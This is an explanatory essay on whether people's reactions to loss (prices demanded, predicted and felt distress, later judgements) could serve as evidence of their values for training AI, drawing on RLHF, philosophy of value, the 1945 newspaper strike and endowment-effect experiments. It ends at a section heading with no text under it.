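# Reactions to loss as evidence of what people value, and their use in training AI

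## How AI systems learn what people want, and what loss would add

Preference learning is the part of AI research that tries to infer, from human behaviour or judgements, what an AI system should aim at. It exists because the aim is usually hard to write down. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot. Nobody has a formula for doing that job well, and a robot trained on a rough one could score highly by behaving in ways its designers never wanted. So developers collect evidence from people. For a chatbot, the evidence is usually a choice between two answers or a rating, such as a thumbs-up.

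People also show what they value when they lose something or might lose it. They may demand a high price to give it up, go to a lot of trouble to get it back, or realize a year later that they hardly noticed it was gone. Any such response, including a response to imagining the loss, is a loss reaction. The questions are whether loss reactions would be better evidence of what people value than choices and ratings are, and what would go wrong if developers trained AI systems on these reactions.

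### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known method of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested an influential early version on simulated robots and video games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. They could also call the two equally good or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the database.

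OpenAI extended the method to general instruction-following in InstructGPT, the language model that immediately preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps.

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to imitate them.
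2. The contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. From these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score.
3. The language model wrote replies to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring replies became more likely. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from where it started, since the score is only a stand-in for what people think and hard enough optimisation will exploit its errors.

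Although no human judges anything in the third step, the contractors preferred the replies of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Getting from rankings to scores takes a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward model's score for reply A. Then the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

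This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks A. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

To fit the model, researchers take the reply the person picked and look for scores that would have made that choice likely. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

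The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. A reward model fitted this way therefore has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting all the scores until the contractors' own sample replies averaged zero. The lack of a natural zero matters little for ranking chatbot answers, but it matters for loss, because a loss is a fall from some starting point. Scores fitted to pairs of replies don't measure how much worse off anyone would be with neither reply, unless "neither" is included as an option.

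RLHF no longer dominates training as it did in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one stage among several. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers reward correct answers directly. They still use preference data to train tone, tact and helpfulness, which a program cannot check in this way. Some of that data now comes from AI judges instead of people, but the leading companies do not publish the proportions.

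### What a choice is supposed to show

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions behind training a model this way: that each person has a preference about the reply in front of them, that the task captures it, and that pooling many people's answers recovers the true signal where they disagree. Disagreement is common; the InstructGPT contractors, for example, agreed with one another 73% of the time.

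People's ratings can contradict their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 finding by the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic that people will choose A over B and then give B the higher number. They also tested the assumptions on two existing datasets by removing the annotators whose answers were least consistent. This reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would tend to cancel out in a large enough pool, but the inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those where one reply is plainly better, probably record a real preference. They worry about contested questions of value, where people often make up an answer on the spot.

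In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people each picked the better of two AI replies over a series of trials and then explained their choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One had picked an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

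This result calls for caution because the page showed one reply with nothing beside it, so the test partly measured memory for forgettable text. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, where the swapped item was the person's own moral opinion, people missed about two thirds of the swaps. That is still a lot, but it suggests that choices are more stable when people already had a view. People already live with most of the things they could lose, which is one reason to hope that their reactions to loss will be better evidence than a verdict on two unfamiliar paragraphs.

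The formula also assumes that mistakes are random, and that people choose the worse option less often the wider the gap between the two. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people depart from ideal choice in systematic ways, such as by giving a loss more weight than an equal gain (loss aversion). A model with no term for loss aversion will either treat it as a value or fail to predict it. The objection applies to evidence from loss at least as much as to evidence from ordinary choices.

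The person who compares two replies sees them before anyone has acted on either, and is usually not the person who asked. Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors mark replies as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They then had contractors mark things that are visible in the text, such as violent content. A person who has lost something does not need to speculate in this way, because the consequences have already happened.

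### Preferences in place of values

A deeper criticism is that preferences are the wrong thing to collect, even if they can be inferred accurately from choices. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the common approach to it "preferentist". They describe it as holding that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy all of their preferences added together.

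Their main complaint about the first of these ideas is that "preference" is a thin concept, which records that one option ranks above another but not why. Someone might pick a blunt reply over a gentle one because it was more honest, or only because it was shorter. The dataset would be the same in both cases, but the two reasons would lead to different choices when the honest reply takes three paragraphs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people build preferences out of reasons and values, and that a system which learns only the preferences will generalise badly to new cases.

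They also doubt that a preference always exists. A person may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a secure life in a country without political freedom. It may be that neither option is better and that the two are not equally good. A single score cannot express that. The closest answer in the video-clip experiments was "cannot compare", and the procedure discarded those answers.

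In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) coded 94 papers on aligning AI with human values against a set of questions. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Only 9% grounded values in principles instead.

The 82% is a fair description of the literature that grew out of RLHF, but weaker evidence about alignment research in general. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known works and collected papers that cited them between 2016 and 2024. All four works are about training on human feedback, including the papers by Christiano and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues, so the search would mostly find research on preferences. The readers who coded the papers also disagreed fairly often. Pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time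 on whether a paper defined value, which is not far above chance, and 86% of the time on whether it treated values as preferences or principles.

Loss reactions are not necessarily the solution. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. In their view, a loss reaction is another piece of evidence that needs explaining, because knowing that someone misses a thing isn't enough to know what was good about it.

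### Four kinds of loss evidence

No established research programme treats reactions to loss as a source of evidence for training AI. A table in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues lists ten types of feedback, including comparisons, rankings, corrections, advice and free-form language. Reactions to loss are not listed, although a complaint about a missing feature could count as language, and a rush to restore it as implicit feedback. The relevant work is scattered across several fields. Economists have studied the prices people put on giving things up. Psychologists have compared predicted feelings with actual ones and studied how feelings fade, and philosophers have argued about which preferences deserve any weight. In machine learning, the closest work is probably on hindsight feedback, in which people judge a system's output after learning, or simulating, its consequences.

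What counts as a reaction to loss varies across these fields. In an invented case, a city wants to replace a small park with a bus depot, and a woman lives across the road.

Before the decision, a surveyor asks her for the smallest yearly payment she would accept in exchange for the park. Her answer, £3,000, is the *price demanded*, which economists call willingness to accept (WTA). Part of the figure reflects how much she values the park, but part may reflect anger at the city or a hope that a large number will stop the plan.

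The surveyor also asks how she expects to feel a year after the closure, and she says miserable. This is the *predicted feeling*. Psychologists call making such predictions affective forecasting.

Suppose a woman's local park closes, and the loss bothers her every morning for a month. By winter she walks along the canal instead and goes weeks without thinking about the park. The strength of this *feeling after a real loss* depends heavily on when someone asks her about it.

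A year later, the surveyor returns and asks the resident whether the street is worse off. She says it is much worse, because she used to know her neighbours through their children playing together, and now she doesn't. That reason had not occurred to her before. Her answer is the *judgement made after living without the thing*, and she gives it without being especially sad.

A system that learned from her price would give the park a great deal of weight, while one that learned from her mood in the second winter would give it almost none and would treat the depot as nearly harmless. She later judged that the park did matter, as her price had implied, but for a reason that had played no part in the price. The pattern also differs from one house to the next. The man next door would have taken £50 and expected to feel nothing, but he lay awake for weeks listening to buses and moved his bedroom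 to the back of the house. He now thinks the depot was a fair trade.

Better measurement would not remove all of this disagreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or a judgement with everything considered. The price demanded is closest to a disposition to choose. The predicted and actual feelings both concern liking, one in advance and one at the time. The later judgement comes closest to considering everything, but it may not settle the matter, because she makes it after a year of getting used to the canal and can compare the street as it is now only with her memory of the park.

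## The case for asking what people would lose

The argument for using loss reactions as evidence draws on economics, philosophy and AI research. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An ordinary choice is evidence of what a little more or a little less of something is worth. It is not evidence of what it is worth to have the thing at all.
2. People seldom choose or rate the goods that are always there, such as clean air or an old friendship.
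3. To value something is partly to be disposed to feel distress at losing it.
4. So reactions to loss are evidence of values that choices miss.

### What ordinary choices leave out

In 1776 Adam Smith observed that nothing is more useful than water, yet it buys almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use but buys a great deal. Economists resolved this paradox in the 1870s by explaining that prices follow a good's marginal value, which is what one more unit is worth to somebody who already has some, rather than its total value.

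Suppose a household would pay up to £200 a litre for its first 5 litres of water each day, which keep everyone alive. It would pay £1 a litre for the next 95, for washing and cooking, and half a penny a litre for another 200, for the garden. The water company charges half a penny a litre, so the household uses all 300 litres and pays £1.50. Losing one litre would deprive it of water it values at half a penny, while losing the whole supply would deprive it of water it values at £1,096 a day. Nobody could work out that second figure from watching how freely the household uses water.

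The reward scores in RLHF have a similar blind spot, since they reflect only the differences between replies.

Some choices put all of something at stake. A family considering a move to somewhere without safe water must decide whether to give up all 300 litres. Economists can also estimate total value from how much less people buy as the price rises, although they rarely observe prices near £200 a litre. The premise therefore holds for everyday choices and for the comparisons that developers usually collect, but not for every choice.

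Many things people value never come up as choices. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not having a scorpion in his bedroom. He values this, but he has never had the chance to show it by running away from one. People's actions can show only part of what they care about, and the rest matters more as an AI system becomes more capable. Information about songs is enough for a program that picks the next one to play, but a system that could cause a new kind of catastrophe needs information about how people would regard events that have never happened.

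De Font-Reaulx does not propose to learn these values from loss. He would infer them from other values, since people want many things only for the sake of something else. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself. Each Impact term is the expected value of some further outcome x if o happens, minus its expected value if o doesn't. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Suppose she thinks it will cut her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and that catching flu would be as bad for her as losing £500. The vaccine is worth nothing in itself, so its value to her is 6% of £500, or £30. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing to her.

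This is a serious alternative to evidence from loss, because nobody has to lose anything. Most people can work out that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, and a good enough AI system could do the same. But the formula relies on the person's own beliefs about what causes what. The woman who lived opposite the park realised only after it was gone that it was how she knew her neighbours. A system that reasoned from her earlier beliefs would have missed this too.

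### Valuing something and minding its loss

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler links valuing to loss in *The Afterlife* (2012). He thinks that someone who values a thing normally believes it is valuable, is prone to various emotions about it, feels that those emotions are deserved, and treats facts about it as reasons to act. Someone who values opera, for instance, will be disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance, and will not think the disappointment silly. Scheffler also sees something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. It would be hard to believe someone who claimed to treasure a friendship but was indifferent to its ending.

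The conclusion depends on inferring value from distress, which is weaker than inferring distress from value. Even if everyone who values a thing would mind losing it, people may also mind losing things they don't value. A smoker who has run out of cigarettes may be frantic and still wish never to have started. Scheffler's account suggests a way to separate the two cases, because it requires that the person feel the emotion is deserved. A researcher would have to record the reaction and then ask whether the person thinks it is deserved.

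Indifference is also hard to interpret. People can judge far more things valuable than they have the time or emotional capacity to value. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, mentions the Icelandic sagas, which someone may sincerely consider great literature without being invested in them at all. If the last copies burned, that person's mild regret would be poor evidence even of their own opinion of the sagas.

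Kubala's main claim is that people can also value something without believing it valuable, which would mean dropping the first of Scheffler's four parts. He imagines Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time, living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship. Rafael starts watching the matches in pubs, learns about the German players and is crushed when Germany loses the final. He still says no when asked whether football is a worthy pursuit. Kubala gives a similar example of a trashy television show. He cannot name anything good about it, but its cancellation would seem to him to merit sadness. Asking people what is valuable would miss both attachments, while their reactions to loss would probably reveal them.

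He also offers a test for whether people value a thing only as a means. If they do, they will give it up without any sense of loss as long as they can get the same benefits elsewhere. If the show were only a way to relax, any equally relaxing show would do. If a person is still sad after being offered a good substitute, that is a sign that they care about the thing itself.

### Removal value

Counterfactual removal compares the world as it is with the world without one thing, after people have adjusted as best they can. Let V be how good a state of the world is by the lights of the people concerned. Then

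removal value of a thing = V(world) − V(best world attainable without the thing)

The words "best attainable" make a large difference. Suppose residents would score their street at 100 with the park, 60 on the day after it closes, and 85 once they have found the canal path and other ways to meet. The removal value is 15, but a survey on the day after the closure would show a loss of 40. Grief also fades for reasons unrelated to substitutes, and removing something from one person can have quite different effects from removing it from everyone.

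Even a perfect measurement of removal value can mislead when things work together. Suppose a lock and its key protect £60 worth of tools in a shed, and each is useless without the other. If neither can be replaced, removing either one costs £60, so adding their removal values would overstate the pair's value as £120. But if a locksmith will cut a new key for £5, the best attainable world without the original key is only £5 worse, so the key's removal value falls to £5.

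Substitutes lead to the opposite error, because adding up the separate losses understates the combined loss. A street has two similar cafés. Residents would value having one at £500 a year and having both at £520, because the second adds only a little variety. Losing just one would therefore cost them £20 a year. A council that asked about each café separately could conclude that closing both would cost residents £40 a year, when it would cost them £520. Friends, newspapers and sources of clean water can also look dispensable when people are asked about them one at a time.

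The obvious remedy is to ask about groups of things as well. Another is to use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each thing contributes over every possible order of adding them. The lock and key are then valued at £30 each and the cafés at £260 each, so the parts add up to the whole. But the number of combinations doubles with each thing added, and twenty things have more than a million. Residents would also still lose only £20 if one café closed, so the £260 doesn't measure that loss.

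### A world without later generations

Philosophers can remove things in thought that nobody could remove in an experiment. Scheffler asks his audience to suppose that they will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He predicts that few people would be indifferent to this, although they would not live to experience it. If he is right, people care about more than their own experiences. The thought would distress them, and that distress is itself an experience, but Scheffler argues that they would have nothing to be distressed about unless the event itself mattered to them.

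He also expects that many projects would seem less worth doing. His main example is cancer research, where success may be decades away and even a cure found tomorrow would help people for only a short time. Much the same applies to political reform, new buildings and protecting the environment.

The asteroid also kills everyone's surviving friends and children, which would be horrifying by itself. Scheffler's infertility scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, avoids this problem because nobody dies early, but no more children are born. He still predicts "apathy, anomie, and despair", as quoted in a review of the later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists the activities he thinks might lose some of their value, possibly including music, history and even the pleasures of food,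 drink and sex.

This would be a striking success for the loss method, because hardly anyone chooses or rates the existence of people in the 23rd century, yet much of what they do choose may depend on it for its value. The evidence is thin, though, since it is one philosopher's prediction of how other people would feel. Scheffler grants that such conjectures are "of questionable reliability" and impossible to verify, and by "we" he means himself and however many other people share his attitudes.

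The book version, *Death and the Afterlife*, printed replies by four other philosophers, including Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf. Frankfurt doubted the forecast because many things that people care about for their own sake, such as music, do not seem to get their importance from anyone who comes later. Wolf asked whether the despair would be justified even if it came, and suggested that people facing the end together would still have good reason to look after one another. Someone could also accept that it could be right to feel sad that no one would follow, but deny that anyone's life would have to be worse overall, since there might be enough other worthwhile things to do.

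These objections apply to many losses besides doomsday. A prediction about a loss can be wrong, a real reaction can be unwarranted, and even warranted sadness may not reflect how much worse things have become. The infertility scenario is a hard case on all three counts because no one can test it.

### A future without boredom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues about what an AI system's goals would have to include by imagining that a human value is missing. In his essay *Value is Fragile*, he describes a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing again and again. Such a mind might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time, across as much of the universe as it could reach.

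Yudkowsky gives two parallel cases. In one, a mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but it has done neither. In the other, a system makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether this second case is possible. Each future keeps nearly everything people value, yet he thinks each would be almost worthless. He describes such a future as "something whose loss you wouldn't mourn," which is itself a loss test.

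On this view, removing boredom would destroy nearly all the value of the future, and so would removing consciousness or the link between feelings and real events. But the three cannot each account for nearly all of that value. As with the lock and the key, the size of each loss indicates which omissions would be disastrous, but it is little evidence of how much of the good in a life comes from being easily bored.

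The size of the loss also depends on the power of the system. A person who never got bored would still be limited by fatigue, hunger and other people. Yudkowsky's imagined mind can rearrange everything within reach to suit its goals, so a small omission from those goals could cause an enormous loss.

He considers the objection that boredom is useful, so any intelligent mind would develop it. He replies that a mind needs only enough curiosity to find the best option available. After that, it does better by its own standards to repeat that option than to keep looking. Human boredom is a desire for novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of evolution.

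A harder objection is that someone who thinks only pleasant experience matters could look at the endless replay and find nothing missing. Yudkowsky leaves most of his defence to earlier essays, and the boredom case relies mainly on readers picturing the result and recoiling. Many probably do, and their reaction is good evidence that they value variety, which few of them would have thought to put on a list of their values, but it isn't evidence that everyone values it.

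### New Yorkers without their newspapers

On 30 June 1945 the deliverymen of eight major New York newspapers went on strike. For seventeen days most readers could not get their usual paper, although they could listen to the radio, buy a few smaller papers or go to some of the publishers' offices for a copy. Losing eight papers at once was a better test of what readers valued than losing one, because they could not simply switch to a close rival.

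Two polling firms found that people missed their newspapers intensely during the newspaper strike. Bernard Berelson wanted to know what they were missing. His study used 60 long interviews in Manhattan, which began after the first week of the strike. Schramm (1960) reprinted it in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

Almost everyone told the interviewers that reading newspapers was very important, usually because papers keep people informed about public affairs. But when asked which stories from before the strike they missed following, only about a third named a serious one, mostly the war in the Far East. Others mentioned a murder case or could not think of anything.

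People revealed other uses for newspapers when they described what had gone wrong in their days. Half said there was something they could not do as well without a paper. They did not know what was on the radio or at the cinema, and a couple of women worried that acquaintances might die without their hearing of it. Some missed the gossip columnists as they would have missed friends. One reader had often condemned the mud-slinging in two tabloids but had stopped because "now I know what it is to be without them". People also read old magazines, apparently without caring much what was in them.

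This fits the argument fairly well, because people gave a respectable answer when asked in general about the importance of newspapers, but revealed a dozen less respectable reasons for valuing them when they had to go without. But at least half of those interviewed also spoke of habit. One walked ten blocks looking for a paper, and another claimed to have lost sleep. Some admitted that they could spend the time better. A few were relieved, including a housewife who thought her nerves would improve without daily news of murders and divorces. So people could miss the paper badly while getting little good from it. As the week went on, those who missed it more outnumbered those who missed it less by about two to one, which Berelson attributes to the loss of a daily ritual.

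He offered the results as hypotheses, not proof. The sample was small and unusually well educated, and it was a quiet period for news, which may have made serious stories easier to do without. Seventeen days is also too short for people to adjust fully, so their reactions don't measure the removal value of a newspaper.

Interviews with readers would miss some effects of a loss. After a later strike in Pittsburgh, the American Newspaper Publishers Association (1951) said in an advertisement that newspapers, like running water, are "seldom fully appreciated except when absent". It quoted the chairman of a local charity drive, who estimated that the fund should have reached 95% of its goal by the day the papers returned, but was below 75%. He blamed the loss of publicity and of a way to reach 10,000 campaign workers. The publishers were selling advertising space, so they had good reason to choose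 a flattering example. Still, a Pittsburgh reader asked about missing the paper is unlikely to have mentioned the charity's shortfall.

### Imagining that a good thing never happened

Strikes are rare and most losses are cruel to impose, so it would be useful if imagining a loss worked as well as experiencing one. In *It's a Wonderful Life* (2008), Koo, Algoe and colleagues tested what happens when people mentally subtract something good from their lives. They suspected that people get used to good things, and that thinking about how one might never have happened makes it surprising again.

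In the first experiment, 65 students were divided into four groups. One group wrote nothing. Students in the other three thought of something they were grateful for, such as a holiday or an achievement. One of these groups only described the event, another wrote about why it was bound to happen and unsurprising, and the last wrote about how it might never have happened and why it was surprising. Everyone then rated 13 feelings on a seven-point scale. The students who had imagined the event not happening felt better than the other three groups, though the effect was modest (a correlation of 0.30). A second experiment with 120 students had almost the same result (0.28).

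For the last experiment, the researchers recruited 88 people who had been with their partner for at least five years and whose satisfaction was at least average. Some spent 15 to 20 minutes writing about how they might never have met their partner. Their satisfaction rose more than that of people who wrote about how they did meet, or about another topic. The effect was smaller (0.21) and barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

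People did not expect this result. Sixteen others each read a description of one of the two exercises about their partner and predicted how it would make them feel. Those who imagined writing about never having met their partner expected to feel somewhat worse than those who imagined telling the story of how they met. After seeing both exercises, 14 of the 16 preferred to tell the story.

The experiments are better evidence about mood than about value. In both student experiments, the researchers also asked how grateful people were for the event. The answers did not differ significantly between the groups, and in the first experiment they averaged above 6.5 out of 7 in every group that answered, which left little room for higher ratings. Koo and colleagues did not test whether people react more strongly when they imagine the absence of something more important, and a method for finding out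 what people value would depend on that. It is also unclear how much of the students' improvement in mood came from imagining the event's absence, since the instructions also told them to explain why the event was surprising.

A much larger test found no special benefit from subtraction. In *The efficacy of seven gratitude interventions for promoting subjective well-being*, Dang, Coles and colleagues (2025) ran one study with 1,155 people and another with 1,579, and preregistered their hypotheses for the second before collecting data. In the subtraction task, people listed five things they were grateful for, chose one, and described what life would be like without it. According to the paper's supplement, they reported more positive feelings than people who did no task, by 0.47 standard deviations in the first study and 0.36 in the second. Compared with people who only listed things they were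 grateful for, the differences were 0.01 and 0.00.

The later study wasn't an exact repeat of the earlier work, because Koo and colleagues asked how the good thing might never have come about, while Dang and colleagues asked what life would be like without it, which is closer to counterfactual removal. Dang and colleagues' subtraction group had also written a gratitude list first, so any benefit of the list was already included. Another possibility, which Scientific American's *What If I'd Never Met My Husband* raised about the original experiments, is that people who feel grateful are already imagining the loss, for example by thinking about being blind to appreciate their eyesight. If so, a gratitude list and a subtraction task would partly measure the same thing, and a researcher could get some loss evidence by asking people what they are thankful for.

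## The endowment effect and loss aversion

A price is the easiest reaction to loss for a computer to learn from, because it is already a number. Economists compare willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would take to give something up, with willingness to pay (WTP), the most the person would pay to get it. The £3,000 a year that the woman opposite the park wanted is a WTA. Standard theory predicts that the two amounts will be nearly equal, unless they are large compared with the person's income.

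People usually demand much more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. In 1980 the economist Richard Thaler reported that people wanted ten to a hundred times more money to accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of sudden death than they would pay to remove the same risk. He called one likely cause the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. If ownership alone raises the prices people demand for losses, a system that learned from those prices would overestimate how much people value what they happen to have.

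### The mug experiments

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested for the effect with coffee mugs. They started with a rehearsal in which 44 students at Cornell University traded tokens. The researchers would redeem each token for an amount of cash that depended on who held it. Since they handed out the tokens at random, about half should have changed hands. The students made 33 trades over three rounds, the same number that theory predicted.

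The researchers then gave every second student a mug that cost $6 at the campus shop. For each price on a list, owners marked whether they would sell and the other students marked whether they would buy. The researchers ran four rounds and picked one at random to be binding. They expected 11 trades in each round but got between one and four. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 after that. Since the tokens had traded freely under much the same rules, the effort of trading probably doesn't explain why so few mugs were sold.

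Two later experiments added a group of choosers, who had no mug and said for each price whether they would rather receive a mug or that amount of cash. The median values were as follows.

| Experiment | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students, Simon Fraser University | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students, University of British Columbia | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

A seller is richer than a buyer by one mug, and a buyer has to spend their own money. Sellers and choosers, however, face the same decision, because each goes home with either a mug or some cash and neither pays anything. The only difference is that the seller already has the mug, yet sellers wanted at least twice as much money as choosers.

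The effect also appears when no money is involved. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment that Knetsch published in 1989, in which students received either a mug or a bar of Swiss chocolate and could swap it for the other. Of those who started with the mug, 89% kept it, while only 10% of those who started with the chocolate swapped it for the mug. When students started with neither item and chose between the two, 56% picked the mug. A researcher who looked only at what students refused to give up could conclude that they strongly prefer the mug or that they strongly prefer the chocolate, depending on which the researcher had handed out.

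Kahneman and colleagues expected the endowment effect mainly for things that people bought to use and cannot easily replace, such as tickets to a sold-out event. By contrast, nobody feels a loss on selling a $5 note for $6, and a shopkeeper doesn't mind parting with stock. An owner also has no reason to refuse an offer that exceeds the price of a perfect substitute. In informal pilots, the effect also seemed weaker when people had only a right to receive the object later.

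### The prospect theory value function

The usual explanation for the mug prices is loss aversion. It is part of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, often what they have now, and pay less attention to how much they end up with in total. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, give the value of an outcome x, measured from the reference point, as

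v(x) = x^α if x is zero or more

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β if x is less than zero

The exponents α and β control the curvature. When they are below 1, each extra dollar won or lost matters less than the one before, so the difference between winning $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and $120. The coefficient λ multiplies every loss. When the exponents are equal, a loss weighs the same as a gain of the same size if λ is 1, and twice as much if λ is 2.

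Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25.

Suppose someone will lose $100 if a coin lands tails. How much would they have to win on heads to make the bet worth taking? Since 100^0.88 is about 57.5, the loss has a value of −2.25 × 57.5, or about −129. The prize x must therefore satisfy x^0.88 = 129, which gives about $251. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which would raise this to about $274.) The median student asked for $202. The formula summarises dozens of different choices, so it does not match each of them closely.

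The same idea applies to mugs. For small sums the curve is nearly straight, so the exponents can be left out. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard reasoning. If a mug is worth G to a chooser who sees it as a gain, a seller who sees giving it up as a loss will want λG, and a buyer who sees the money as a loss will pay only G/λ. With a G of $3 and a λ of 2.25, the seller wants $6.75, the chooser switches to cash at $3, and the buyer offers $1.33.

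The predictions for sellers and choosers are close to the results at Simon Fraser, but buyers there offered $2.87. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people were reluctant to sell and did not much mind paying. The other experiment supports this conclusion less well, because buyers offered $1.50 less than choosers.

### Other explanations of the gap

Loss aversion is one of several explanations for the endowment effect. They differ on whether a high selling price is a mistake or an accurate measure of how much the owner values the item, so the choice between them affects how much that price should count as evidence.

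In 1991 the economist Michael Hanemann showed that WTA can greatly exceed WTP without any loss aversion. Wealth limits what people can pay but not what they can demand, so the gap can be very large when money can't buy a good substitute. Someone with £20,000 cannot pay much more than that for the only drug that will save her sight, but she might refuse any sum to go without it, and neither answer would be an error. This could explain much of the gap for a park, but not the gap for mugs, since mugs are cheap and choosers were as rich as sellers.

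Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler suspected that the participants had misunderstood the procedure. People who haggle learn to ask for more than they would accept and offer less than they would pay, and they may keep doing so even when stating their true price would serve them better. In 2005 Plott and Zeiler trained participants, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, and the gap for mugs disappeared. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden followed a similar procedure in 2011 and also found no gap for mugs, but they did find one for lottery tickets. Chapman and colleagues reanalysed five of those lotteries and found average WTA/WTP ratios from 1.11 to 2.19, with medians from 1 to 1.33. So misunderstanding may account for much of the original result, but probably not for every gap.

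Trading experience also seems to reduce the endowment effect. At sports card shows, John List gave people one of two items of similar value and offered to exchange it for the other. Ordinary collectors mostly kept what they had, while professional dealers swapped nearly half the time, as standard theory predicts. Dealers may also swap more readily because they think of most objects as stock. Kahneman and colleagues had reported that the gap between selling and buying prices did not shrink systematically with repetition, although in one of their experiments the median seller's price fell from 3.8 times the median buyer's to 1.8 times over five rounds. Hardly anyone has experience selling something like a park, so trading experience may not reduce the effect there.

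Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2009) argued that the endowment effect comes from attachment to one's own things, not the prospect of losing them. They gave some buyers a mug and asked what they would pay for a second, identical one. These buyers were not about to lose a mug, so loss aversion predicts that they would offer the same as buyers who had none, but they offered about as much as sellers demanded. If this holds generally, a selling price reflects how much people like a thing once they own it, and it would exceed a buyer's price even without the prospect of loss.

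Query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan tested in 2007, attributes the gap between sellers' and choosers' prices to the order in which people think of reasons. Sellers think first about why they might keep the mug, which makes it harder for them to think of reasons to take the money. Choosers tend to do the opposite. When the researchers had people list their reasons in the reverse order, the gap largely disappeared. A survey about losses could therefore change people's prices by asking what they like about a thing before asking what it is worth.

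Another explanation is that people don't know what a mug is worth to them. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021) reports that David Gal ran a mug experiment as a graduate student in 2003 and got the typical result. Gal, who became a prominent critic of loss aversion, attributes the gap to inertia, arguing that people with only a vague idea of a mug's value see little reason to trade in either direction. A theory called Cautious Utility, as Chapman and colleagues describe it, makes a similar prediction. Someone who thinks a mug is worth between $3 and $7 to them will not sell for less than $7 or pay more than $3. The gap would then measure uncertainty, and the selling price would be the top of the range.

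Several of these explanations could be true at once. Training should remove the extra amount people demand to give something up if it comes from misunderstanding, but if it comes from a lack of substitutes, removing it would discard real information about how hard the thing is to replace.

### How large and how common loss aversion is

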